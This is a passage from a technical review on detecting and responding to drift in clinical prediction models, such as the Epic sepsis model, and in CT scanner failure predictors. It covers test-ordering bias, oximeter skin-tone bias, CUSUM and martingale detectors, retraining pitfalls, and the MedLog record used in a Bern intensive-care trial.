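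Even this range may be optimistic. Several studies reused the same few public datasets, so they do not amount to 34 independent groups of patients. Where a study reported several models, Lee and colleagues generally took the best-performing one or the study's primary model. Models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a slightly higher pooled AUROC (0.926) than those that predicted it within four hours (0.894), although more distant events should be harder to predict. The prediction intervals overlapped, and differences between the studies could easily explain the gap.

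### What the timing of a test reveals

A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient, so the order carries information before there is a result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006. It examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival.

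For 233 of the tests (86%), whether the test was ordered at all was associated with the chance of survival. The researchers could compare timing with results for 174 tests. For 118 of these (68%), the hour, day of the week and frequency of testing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

A model can use this information well as long as ordering habits stay the same. If a hospital starts running a test on every patient each morning, an order for that test no longer indicates that a clinician is worried, even though the patients and the laboratory equipment have not changed. In the terms used earlier, the change in usage has shifted *P*(*y* | *x*). *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, published in November 2026, lists tests ordered on suspicion among its sources of bias and includes control analyses to measure how much its model relies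 on the pattern of testing.

Service logs can reflect an engineer's suspicions in the same way. An engineer who hears a strange noise from a CT scanner may run extra calibrations, which the log records. A model trained on that log could learn that extra calibrations precede tube replacements. It would score well in a retrospective test, but in live use its alert would go to an engineer who already suspected a fault.

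### Predictions made before treatment

In practice, a model may alert doctors only to what they already know. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original Epic model for this problem on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem (lactate in the blood rises when tissues receive too little oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then removed the later predictions in stages.

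| Predictions included | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the precision is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%), so an alert gave staff no information about whether a patient had sepsis. Excluding predictions made after a blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding those made after a fluid order left it at 0.61. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from what clinicians did when they suspected an infection.

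Two other effects may have contributed. Earlier predictions use less data, which would make any model less accurate. The study also used each patient's highest score. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. If the scores for patients without sepsis covered their whole stay, the study compared the highest of a few scores with the highest of several hundred. This could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model predicted no worse than chance.

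An Epic spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. A model with a low AUROC could still improve outcomes if its alerts speed up treatment for patients who staff already suspect are deteriorating, but it would not then be providing an early warning.

The revised version does better on this test, though by how much is uncertain. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues followed Kamran's method and, under Sepsis-3, found no decline when they kept only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only those made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75,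 but the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when cases are more common, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the remaining group contained a larger share of septic patients. If so, the two AUROCs describe different populations, and the drop is not due only to worse prediction.

A model may predict sepsis before its official onset but still later than clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres were surveyed using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. All the cases were septic, which may have made the clinicians quicker to treat than they would be on a ward. Even so, the revised Epic model's median warning was much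 shorter, at 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth.

Kamran's method would be easy to apply to scanners. A developer could discard every prediction made after the first service call, extra calibration or order for a spare tube, and check how much of the model's accuracy remained. None of the CT studies described earlier reports such a test.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. How much of each colour the blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, and the device uses the ratio between the two to estimate oxygen saturation. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Compared with the reference measurement, a sample of arterial blood, oximeters on average overestimate oxygen more in people with darker skin, so a dangerously low level is more likely to go unnoticed in them.

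For a prediction model, this error is an offset that differs between groups of patients. Suppose two patients both have a true saturation of 89%, but the oximeter reads 90% for one and 93% for the other. A model that treats readings below 92% as a warning sign will respond only to the first. Retraining on data from both patients does not remove the error, because a reading of 93% can correspond to different true saturations in different people and the model has no input that distinguishes them. The heart-rate experiment described earlier could not reveal this problem because every man's readings had the same bias.

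The usual audit, which calculates a separate AUROC for each racial group, could also miss such an offset, because an offset shared by everyone in a group barely changes that group's AUROC. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran this kind of audit and found no major disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates explained. The offset shows up when the same threshold is applied to all patients. At a fixed threshold, Tuttle and colleagues report recall of 63% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. There were only 77 cases of sepsis among the Black patients, so their recall is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way and can neither confirm nor rule out a harmful difference. Race is also only a rough guide to skin tone, and recall depends on many inputs besides oxygen.

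A direct test would compare oximeter readings with arterial samples taken at the same time, then run the model on each and count the alerts that change. The outcome label also needs checking, because some researchers use oximeter readings to score organ function when there is no arterial sample. The same error would then cause both the model and its test to miss the illness. Scanner fleets can have a similar fault if the thermocouples in one model year read low, but developers can correct it more easily because the record normally includes the scanner's model and year.

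### Stable ranking, changing calibration

A model's ability to rank patients by risk can deteriorate separately from its calibration. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined both in models predicting delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. Researchers at Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and their clinical partners trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones to simulate deployment without affecting patients. The community hospital in Nürtingen supplied training data up to 2017 and test data for 2018–2021. For the heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, the periods were 2017–2018 and 2019–2021.

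The models' ranking of patients by risk was stable, with no significant change in AUROC between years for any condition at either hospital. The largest decline over the test period was from 0.976 to 0.962, for delirium in Nürtingen. An earlier comparison by the same team found an average difference of 0.6 percentage points between live use and retrospective tests (94.2% against 94.8%). These high values are for predictions at discharge. The diagnosis codes for sepsis and delirium had no onset time, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after the illness had begun.

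Alerts were less stable. The table gives the results for sepsis in Nürtingen. The last column assumes that every septic patient triggered an alert, so the real ratios would be higher.

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUROC | False alerts per correct alert, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.9% | 0.963 | 6 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.1% | 0.964 | 8 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.7% | 0.955 | 11 |
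| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.2% | 0.956 | 9 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, yet 45% more patients triggered an alert. The rise began before the pandemic. The researchers think a likely cause is that staff recorded more observations per patient each year, giving the model more data for estimating risk. This cannot be the full explanation, because the number of observations also grew in Bad Oeynhausen, where alerts stayed level.

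The calibration curves, which compare predicted with observed risk, moved away from the ideal line for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury. Kidney injury was more common, so the team repeated its analysis with fewer patients and a lower rate of injury, but still found no shift. The labels may explain the difference. A fixed rule based on laboratory values defined kidney injury, whereas sepsis and delirium depended on diagnosis codes, and coding habits change. If changes in coding caused the shift, the models may have been as good as before.

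The paper concludes that none of this reduced the models' clinical usefulness. It relies on net benefit, which credits correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = *TP*/*N* − (*FP*/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the alert threshold. For sepsis in Nürtingen the threshold was a risk of 2.67%, which gives a false alert 1/36 the weight of a correct one. By this weighting, the 5.3 extra alerts per 100 patients are no worse than missing about one septic patient in eleven. The weighting may be medically reasonable, but a nurse who has to respond to the alerts might give false ones more weight. An unnecessary CT tube replacement costs much more than an unnecessary check on a patient, so the same increase in false alarms could make a model that predicts tube failure not worth using.

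As a response, the researchers propose recalibration. They had already used one method, Platt scaling, to correct the models before the test period. It converts a raw score *s* into a probability with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*)))

If a group of patients with a predicted risk of 4% has an actual risk of 2%, lowering *b* by about 0.7 corrects the prediction. As long as *a* is positive, a higher score still gives a higher probability, so the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same.

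For that reason, recalibration could restore sensible alert rates in Nürtingen, but it could not have fixed the original Epic model at Michigan. That model had an AUROC of 0.47 before treatment, which means it ranked patients in roughly random order, and adjusting the probabilities cannot correct the ranking. It needed different inputs or retraining. Recalibration also requires outcome data. A community hospital sees enough sepsis cases in a year to estimate *a* and *b*, but a hospital with two tube failures a year has too little data and would have to use failure records from other hospitals, whose scanners may run under different conditions.

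## Methods for monitoring and updating models

A hospital with two tube failures a year would need a long time to detect from failures alone that its model had become unreliable. The sensors, the model's input data, and what technicians find when they respond to an alarm can provide earlier evidence.

### Four things to monitor

| What to monitor | What it can reveal | What it can miss | When the evidence arrives |
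|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Blanks, stuck values, offsets | Errors shared with the reference instrument | Within minutes, or at the next calibration check |
| Input distributions | Hotter rooms, heavier use, new software | New tubes that fail at formerly safe readings | After days or weeks of data |
| Prediction errors | Missed failures, false alarms, poor calibration | Failures that maintenance prevented | After the prediction period and the repair |
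| Consequences of alarms | Wasted inspections, ignored alerts | Failures that raised no alarm | Usually days after each alarm |

The quickest way to check a sensor is to look for readings that a working one should not produce, such as the same temperature for a week. A small offset is harder to find because detecting it requires a reference. After an idle weekend, a tube's oil should have cooled to about room temperature, so a technician could compare the two readings on Monday morning. This would reveal a constant offset of five degrees, but it would miss a loose thermocouple that registers only 80% of the difference between tube and room temperature, because the thermocouple reads correctly when that difference is zero. To detect this fault, the technician would have to repeat the comparison with the tube hot.

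Alerts about sensor faults should go to someone who can fix them. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes a system for tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City with alerts for nurses when an oximeter probe has slipped and alerts for doctors when the disease is getting worse. Maintenance software could likewise separate alerts to check the thermocouple from alerts to check the tube.

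Monitoring a model's inputs requires no failure labels, but nearly all the inputs come from healthy machines. Those data can change little while the model loses its ability to recognise damage, as happened with the rebuilt hydraulic actuator.

Prediction errors are the most direct evidence of a model's performance, but they are also the slowest to obtain. If a model predicts failure within seven days, each label takes at least seven days, plus the time a technician needs to confirm the cause. Collecting enough labels takes far longer. A hospital with two failures a year would have only ten failures to evaluate after five years.

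A model that forecasts oil temperature can be checked against the next reading within minutes. But a growing forecast error may mean that the machine is failing, the sensor is faulty or the model is out of date, so the error does not replace a label recording whether the machine failed.

If technicians begin to dismiss alerts without inspecting the scanner, the hospital will spend less on inspections and may mistakenly think that the model has improved.

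### A cumulative-sum detector

Ordinary variation hides small shifts in daily readings. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, is a drift detector that adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. The developer first standardises each reading by subtracting the sensor's normal mean and dividing by its normal standard deviation. The result, *x*(*t*), is 0 on an average day and 1 on a day one standard deviation above average. The detector then calculates

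*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the shift that the developer wants to find. With *k* = 0.5, an average day subtracts 0.5 from the sum, which cannot fall below zero. If readings rise by one standard deviation, each day adds 0.5 on average, so the sum needs about ten days to reach a limit of 5. A second sum, using −*x*(*t*), finds readings that have become too low.

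The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses simulated readings, which could represent daily oil temperatures, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations.

| Day | Reading | *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
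| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 12, the fifth day after the change. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off, because no reading came near 65. The chapter also gives average detection times for a two-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Days until CUSUM alarm | Days until a single reading passes three standard deviations |
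|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A false alarm every 465 days is tolerable for one sensor, but 1,000 stable devices with one monitored sensor each would produce about two a day (1,000 / 465). By a standard approximation, raising the limit to about 9.1 would cut this to one a month across all 1,000 devices, but a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 19 days to detect.

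These figures assume that daily readings are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer knows their true mean and standard deviation. A mean estimated from 30 days of data has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is wrong by 0.2 standard deviations, the same approximation gives a false alarm about every 190 days. Temperatures also tend to be similar from one day to the next, so one hot week can push the sum over the limit. Developers can reduce this problem by monitoring the difference between the oil temperature and the value expected from the room temperature and the day's scanning.

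A CUSUM of the mean misses faults such as a sensor stuck at its usual temperature, because *x* is then 0 every day and the sum never grows.

After a repair, a hospital may want to check quickly that the correction worked. Starting both CUSUM sums at 2.5 instead of 0 shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only slightly, to 430 days.

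### Martingale monitors

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm, even if the sensor is stable. A martingale monitor limits the chance of ever raising one. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a neural network to distinguish older samples from more recent ones. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each guess. After *n* guesses, of which *s* were right, the stake is

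*M* = e^*s* / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*

Each right guess by the network multiplies the stake by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average 1, so the stake grows on average only if the network distinguishes new data from old better than chance. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 100 times its original value. If the data have not changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1% by Doob's inequality, however long monitoring continues. Among 1,000 stable devices, at most ten on average would ever give a false alarm.

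The low false-alarm rate makes detection slower and less sensitive. Even if the network always guessed right, the stake would take 13 guesses to reach 100. With these settings, the stake tends to shrink unless more than 62% of guesses are right, so a subtle shift that allowed only 55% would probably never trigger an alarm.

The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that their order carries no information when there is no shift. Daily scanner readings violate this requirement because a network could distinguish July readings from January readings even when the scanner is working properly. Hindy and colleagues avoided a similar problem by treating each complete aircraft journey along a runway as one sample. A hospital would need similarly separate samples and reference data covering a full year.

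The simulated aircraft steered by camera. One monitor checked the images and another checked the aircraft's position relative to the centre line. On average, camera noise triggered the image monitor after 15 samples, and a new airport triggered the position monitor after 22. An older martingale method took 38 and 63 samples, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm in the runs without a shift, which lasted up to 200 samples.

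Each monitor eventually responds to both kinds of shift, so the remedy depends on which monitor responds first. Diagnosing a CT tube this way would be harder because an offset in the thermocouple raises both the temperature reading and the predicted risk, just as real overheating would. At least one monitor should therefore use a measurement that the thermocouple cannot affect, such as room temperature or scan time.

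### Estimating performance without labels

Drift detectors show that data have changed, but not how accurate the model now is. Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, do this with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The developer uses labelled cases from the original setting to choose a score threshold, so that the set of classes scoring above it contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled cases by averaging the scores within each set and then across cases.

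With a threshold of 0.3, a tube that scores 0.95 for "faulty" and 0.05 for "working" has only "faulty" in its set, with a score of 0.95. A tube that scores 0.6 and 0.4 has both classes in its set, with an average of 0.5. The estimated accuracy for the two tubes is the mean of these values, 72.5%. The estimate falls if more tubes receive uncertain scores after a change.

The chosen rate holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution shift violates this assumption, so the accuracy estimate is not guaranteed. They tested the estimate on several kinds of medical image, including mammograms from four types of scanner. Models trained on images from the first type rated breast density correctly in 70% of cases from that type. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on the other three types, using the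 better of two conformal variants in each case.

| Scanner type | True accuracy | Error of conformal estimate (points) | Error after temperature scaling (points) | Error of best simpler method after scaling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 21.4 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 17.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 51% | 24.4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Unscaled estimates tended to be too high. An overestimate of 24 points would make a model with 51% accuracy appear to have 75%, which is higher than its accuracy on its original scanner. Temperature scaling, which uses labelled cases to make overconfident scores less extreme, helped considerably, but it requires the model's raw outputs, which the makers of commercial models may not provide. After scaling, simpler methods based on confidence did better than the conformal ones on all three scanners. However, a different simple method was best on each scanner, and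 a hospital could not know in advance which to use.

Methods that estimate accuracy from the model's scores cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the scores, and therefore the estimate, stay the same however many tubes fail. Accuracy is also the wrong measure to estimate when failures are rare.

### Tests on hospital data

Several tests of drift detectors use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples through a measure of similarity between cases, *k*:

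MMD² = average *k* among old cases + average *k* among new cases − 2 × average *k* between old and new cases

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. Shuffling cases between the two samples many times shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied a drift detection test to 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the average AUROC of a model that looked for 14 abnormalities in the X-rays barely changed. Many hospitals and researchers at the time tracked performance as a proxy for drift, and this result showed that data can drift while performance stays nearly the same.

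A model's average performance can remain stable even when its performance worsens for some conditions. When Kore and colleagues simulated a larger share of patients from one hospital site, the averages across all abnormalities changed by less than 3%, but results for individual abnormalities were more sensitive.

Sensitivity varied with the kind of patient and the amount of data. The detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 or over. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never did. A hospital with three CT scanners would need more than three and a half years to collect 4,000 scanner-days. Daily sensor summaries are much simpler than X-ray images, so a detector might need fewer of them, but tests like this are unlikely to give small hospitals quick results.

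*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks. Its shift detector applied MMD to the model's outputs, so it needed no outcome labels. The detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often staff ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their test for troponin (a marker of heart damage) with a more sensitive version. In these data, a change in usage had a clearer effect than a change of instrument.

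The results for different patient groups warrant caution because the published margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting values. These margins measure how much training varies and reflect little of the uncertainty caused by small patient groups.

Changes inside a model can also be harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models in directions that the final layer does not use, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A detector that monitored the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, and one that monitored the outputs raised none.

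The team then changed the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) would worsen. Neither measure of internal change predicted this better than guessing the average worsening. For AUROC, however, a measure of internal change ranked best, so the right monitor depends on which kind of error matters. Both models had fallen short of the team's minimum AUROC of 0.75, so the alarm rates may not apply to better models.

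A detector that gives equal weight to every sensor in the scanner could raise the same kind of pointless alarm for a tube model. A change in gantry tilt, for example, should not prompt a tube inspection if the model hardly uses tilt.

Severe weather is one of the few environmental changes whose harm to model performance has been measured. Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million predictions of whether patients in a New York health system would miss appointments. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points on average, and AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.65. Staff could have anticipated the problem from a weather forecast, without a drift detector.

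### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate or replace the sensor | The reading is wrong but the machine is unchanged | A reference measurement | Stored readings keep the old error |
| Change the alarm threshold | The model ranks machines well but raises too many or too few alarms | Recent alarms and failures | Fewer false alarms but more missed failures |
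| Recalibrate the model | The ranking is good but the predicted risks are too high or low | Recent failures | Too few failures for a reliable correction |
| Retrain the model | The link between readings and failure has changed | Trustworthy readings and many labels | The model learns errors or forgets old conditions |
| Adapt the model to a new domain | A new site or scanner has few labels | Data from the new setting and knowledge of what has stayed the same | The adjustment hides a real difference |
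| Return to scheduled maintenance | The cause is unknown or the model is unreliable | A current schedule and enough staff | The hospital loses early warnings |

Hindy and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong remedy harmed the model's predictions in their aircraft simulation. Its mean squared error was 0.17 before any shift.

| Remedy | Error with a noisy camera | Error at a new airport |
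|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Replace the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |
| Retrain, with more weight on recent data | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Retrain, with equal weight on all data | 0.549 | 0.430 |

In the simulation, replacing a working camera barely reduced the error, and retraining the model to compensate for a faulty camera left the error at more than twice its original level. The choice between replacement and retraining was unusually clear because each run had one known cause of error and a new camera presumably removed all the noise. It would be harder in a hospital, where a room may overheat and a thermocouple may drift in the same week.

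The team also compared monitoring with a policy of applying every remedy at fixed intervals. When the interval matched the average time between shifts, the fixed policy led to between three and six crashes per 1,000 steps, while monitoring led to none. When the interval was halved, the fixed policy had a lower average error than monitoring (0.248 against 0.281) but still led to about four crashes, because a shift could begin just after a round of remedies. These results concern when to repair a model and do not show whether technicians should service a scanner at fixed intervals.

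Domain adaptation is meant to make data from a new setting resemble the model's training data. A simple version rescales every scanner's temperatures to the same mean. This corrects a scanner that reads high because of its thermocouple, but it also removes the warning sign when the reading is high because the tube is deteriorating. A developer should therefore estimate the correction while the tube is known to be healthy, such as shortly after installation and inspection.

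When a hospital has labels, it can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on local data. In Toronto, training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 on average compared with models transferred from elsewhere. Community hospitals gained slightly more from a model trained only on hospitals of their own type. The model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as more community data was added. A manufacturer that combines data from busy trauma centres and quiet clinics could see the same effect, so it should check the model's performance separately for each type of site after every update.

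Returning to scheduled maintenance is the safest response while staff look for the cause. This changes little for a US hospital's CT scanner, because the hospital must follow the manufacturer's schedule anyway. If a hospital has used a model to justify servicing infusion pumps less often, it needs to know which services are now overdue and have technicians available to do them.

### When retraining makes a model worse

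Retraining assumes that new data are a better guide to the future than old data. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a malfunction that corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch. A model retrained on that batch would be worse than one left unchanged.

Retraining a model on data from a faulty sensor can do similar damage, even if every label is right. Suppose a scanner's tube is at risk above 70 °C, and its thermocouple slips and reads ten degrees too low. The model begins to miss dangerous days, so the developer retrains it on recent data, and it learns to raise the alarm at 60 °C. After a technician reattaches the thermocouple, the model raises a false alarm on every healthy day between 60 and 70 °C. If the developer had trained one model for ten scanners and only one had the fault, the other nine could have had false alarms from the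 day of the update.

When alarms prevent failures, retraining can turn those alarms off and later on again. Suppose a certain pattern of arcs and hot oil appears in 100 scanner-weeks a year across a large fleet, and half of these would end in tube failure without intervention. The model raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 20%, and technicians prevent 40 of the 50 failures. The records therefore show 10 failures in 100 weeks, so a model retrained on that year estimates the risk at 10% and stops raising the alarm. The next year all 50 tubes fail, and retraining restores the alarm. Anyone who looked only at the failure counts might conclude that the tubes had become unreliable.

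Labelling every early replacement as a failure would break the cycle but train the model to repeat its own false alarms. If manufacturers get the old tubes back, it may be better for an engineer to examine each one for damaged seals or metal on the glass and label it as worn or sound. If nobody examines a tube, the developer can treat its record as censored, but survival methods need caution when a prediction caused the replacement.

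Rauba and colleagues propose diagnosing the cause before choosing a remedy. Their system first assigns a probability to each possible cause, such as 95% for bad data and 3% for concept shift. It then proposes remedies suited to the likely causes and tests each one before adopting it. A language model does the diagnosis and suggests the remedies. They measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy,

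*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each cause and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is zero when the system is sure of one cause and highest when all are equally likely. A low value doesn't make a diagnosis right, however. A system that had no room-temperature reading could confidently blame the thermocouple for a broken air conditioner.

The test data matter as much as the diagnosis. If the developer tests an updated tube model on more readings from the slipped thermocouple, a model that has learned the sensor's error will score best. A safer test would use data from periods when a technician had checked the sensor, together with older failures from several seasons.

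Keeping old failures in the training data also guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Hurtado and colleagues note that retraining on all old and new data is a common remedy for changing conditions, but becomes impractical when the data grow very quickly. A hospital has few enough tube records to retrain on all of them, and failures are too rare to discard. Updating only on the latest few months could leave the model with no training data from summer.

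Subasri and colleagues tested several update rules on 18 months of data that included the start of the pandemic. Updating when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and training for too long on recent data caused forgetting. The best setting used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes.

It is unclear how much the updates helped. The paper reports that they raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less for this to be true, but the original model's reported values were between 0.75 and 0.87 in several patient groups. The figure may be a misprint or reflect a short period of very poor performance. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the gain, which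 would make the gain look larger than it would be in a new period.

### Repeated local validation

Hellmeier and colleagues argue that a hospital should validate a model repeatedly on its own data, regardless of how the manufacturer tested it before sale. In their framework, the manufacturer first tests the model at an outside institution and obtains certification. The hospital then tests it on local historical data, and the manufacturer fine-tunes it if necessary. The hospital and manufacturer repeat this local testing and fine-tuning for as long as the model is in use.

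A new round of checks starts on a fixed schedule, after an event such as a safety incident or new equipment, or when continuous monitoring raises an alarm. Checks are frequent at first and can become less frequent if the model proves stable. For a CT tube model, useful trigger events would include a new tube supplier, a software update, a replaced thermocouple and a change in opening hours.

A hospital can validate a model on its own and stop using it if it performs badly. Fine-tuning a commercial model requires technical access and may have regulatory consequences, so the hospital generally has to leave it to the manufacturer. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends combining preventive and reactive measures, because each has limitations that the others can offset.

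Hellmeier and colleagues support their framework with the history of the Epic Sepsis Model and do not report a trial of the framework itself. They also say that the framework works only where hospitals can obtain true outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. This is a serious obstacle to predicting equipment failure, because a hospital with three scanners might have no new tube failure to include in a quarterly validation. The hospital could still check the sensors and count false alarms.

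### The MedLog record and the Bern trial

Many of these checks are impossible without a record of what the model received and predicted. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard nine-field record that software creates each time a medical AI model runs. The examples below adapt these fields to a CT tube.

| Field | Possible entry for a CT tube model |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the prediction and a unique identifier |
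| Model | Name and version |
| User | The monitoring program that requested the prediction |
| Target | Serial numbers of the scanner and tube |
| Inputs | Oil temperature, voltage and scan time, with the age of each reading |
| Internal artefacts | The inputs that most influenced the score |
| Outputs | Predicted risk and any alarm |
| Outcomes | What the technician found, and why anyone replaced the tube |
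| Feedback | The technician's opinion of the alert |

Software can add the last two fields weeks later. The identifier then links a technician's finding to the exact readings and model version that produced the alarm, a link that an ordinary work order lacks.

The most detailed test took place in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. BEACON, a pair of models that predict circulatory or respiratory failure, calculated each patient's risk every five minutes. MedLog stored 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days. The developers had trained the models on older data, and the hospital had changed its data management system in 2024. They therefore tested the models on past data from the new system, then ran them silently for a short time before showing alerts to doctors.

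Staff soon complained about alarms just after admission. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated, so the team stopped sending them.

The records also showed that the model predicted lower risk for patients without a recent lactate test, which staff had not noticed. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order frequent tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of tests with low risk. Part of the difference may arise because patients who are tested frequently are often sicker.

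The developers had looked for this bias before deployment and found little, but their analysis left out periods with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements, which is when results become old. A tube model could have the same problem if its software filled gaps with the last valid temperature. Recording the age of each reading would let developers find such cases and let the software withhold a prediction when the readings were too old.

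Alarms may also change the data that the model receives. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests, because doctors could have independently noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarm. If the alarms did cause the extra tests, they would give the model more recent data and could make further alarms more likely.

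Noori and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to track the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The CUSUM briefly reached 0.231, above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. They think small numbers of patients caused the spike. The limit was also uncertain, because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods.

The pilot was part of a randomized trial in which two sections of the intensive care unit take turns using the alerts. The trial will compare deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. The MedLog analysis covered only patients in the group with alerts, so it shows how the model behaved but not whether it helped patients. A hospital group could use the same design for scanners, with sites taking turns to receive tube alerts, and compare hours of downtime with and without them.

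### US and EU rules on monitoring and updates

In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes to medical AI in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application.

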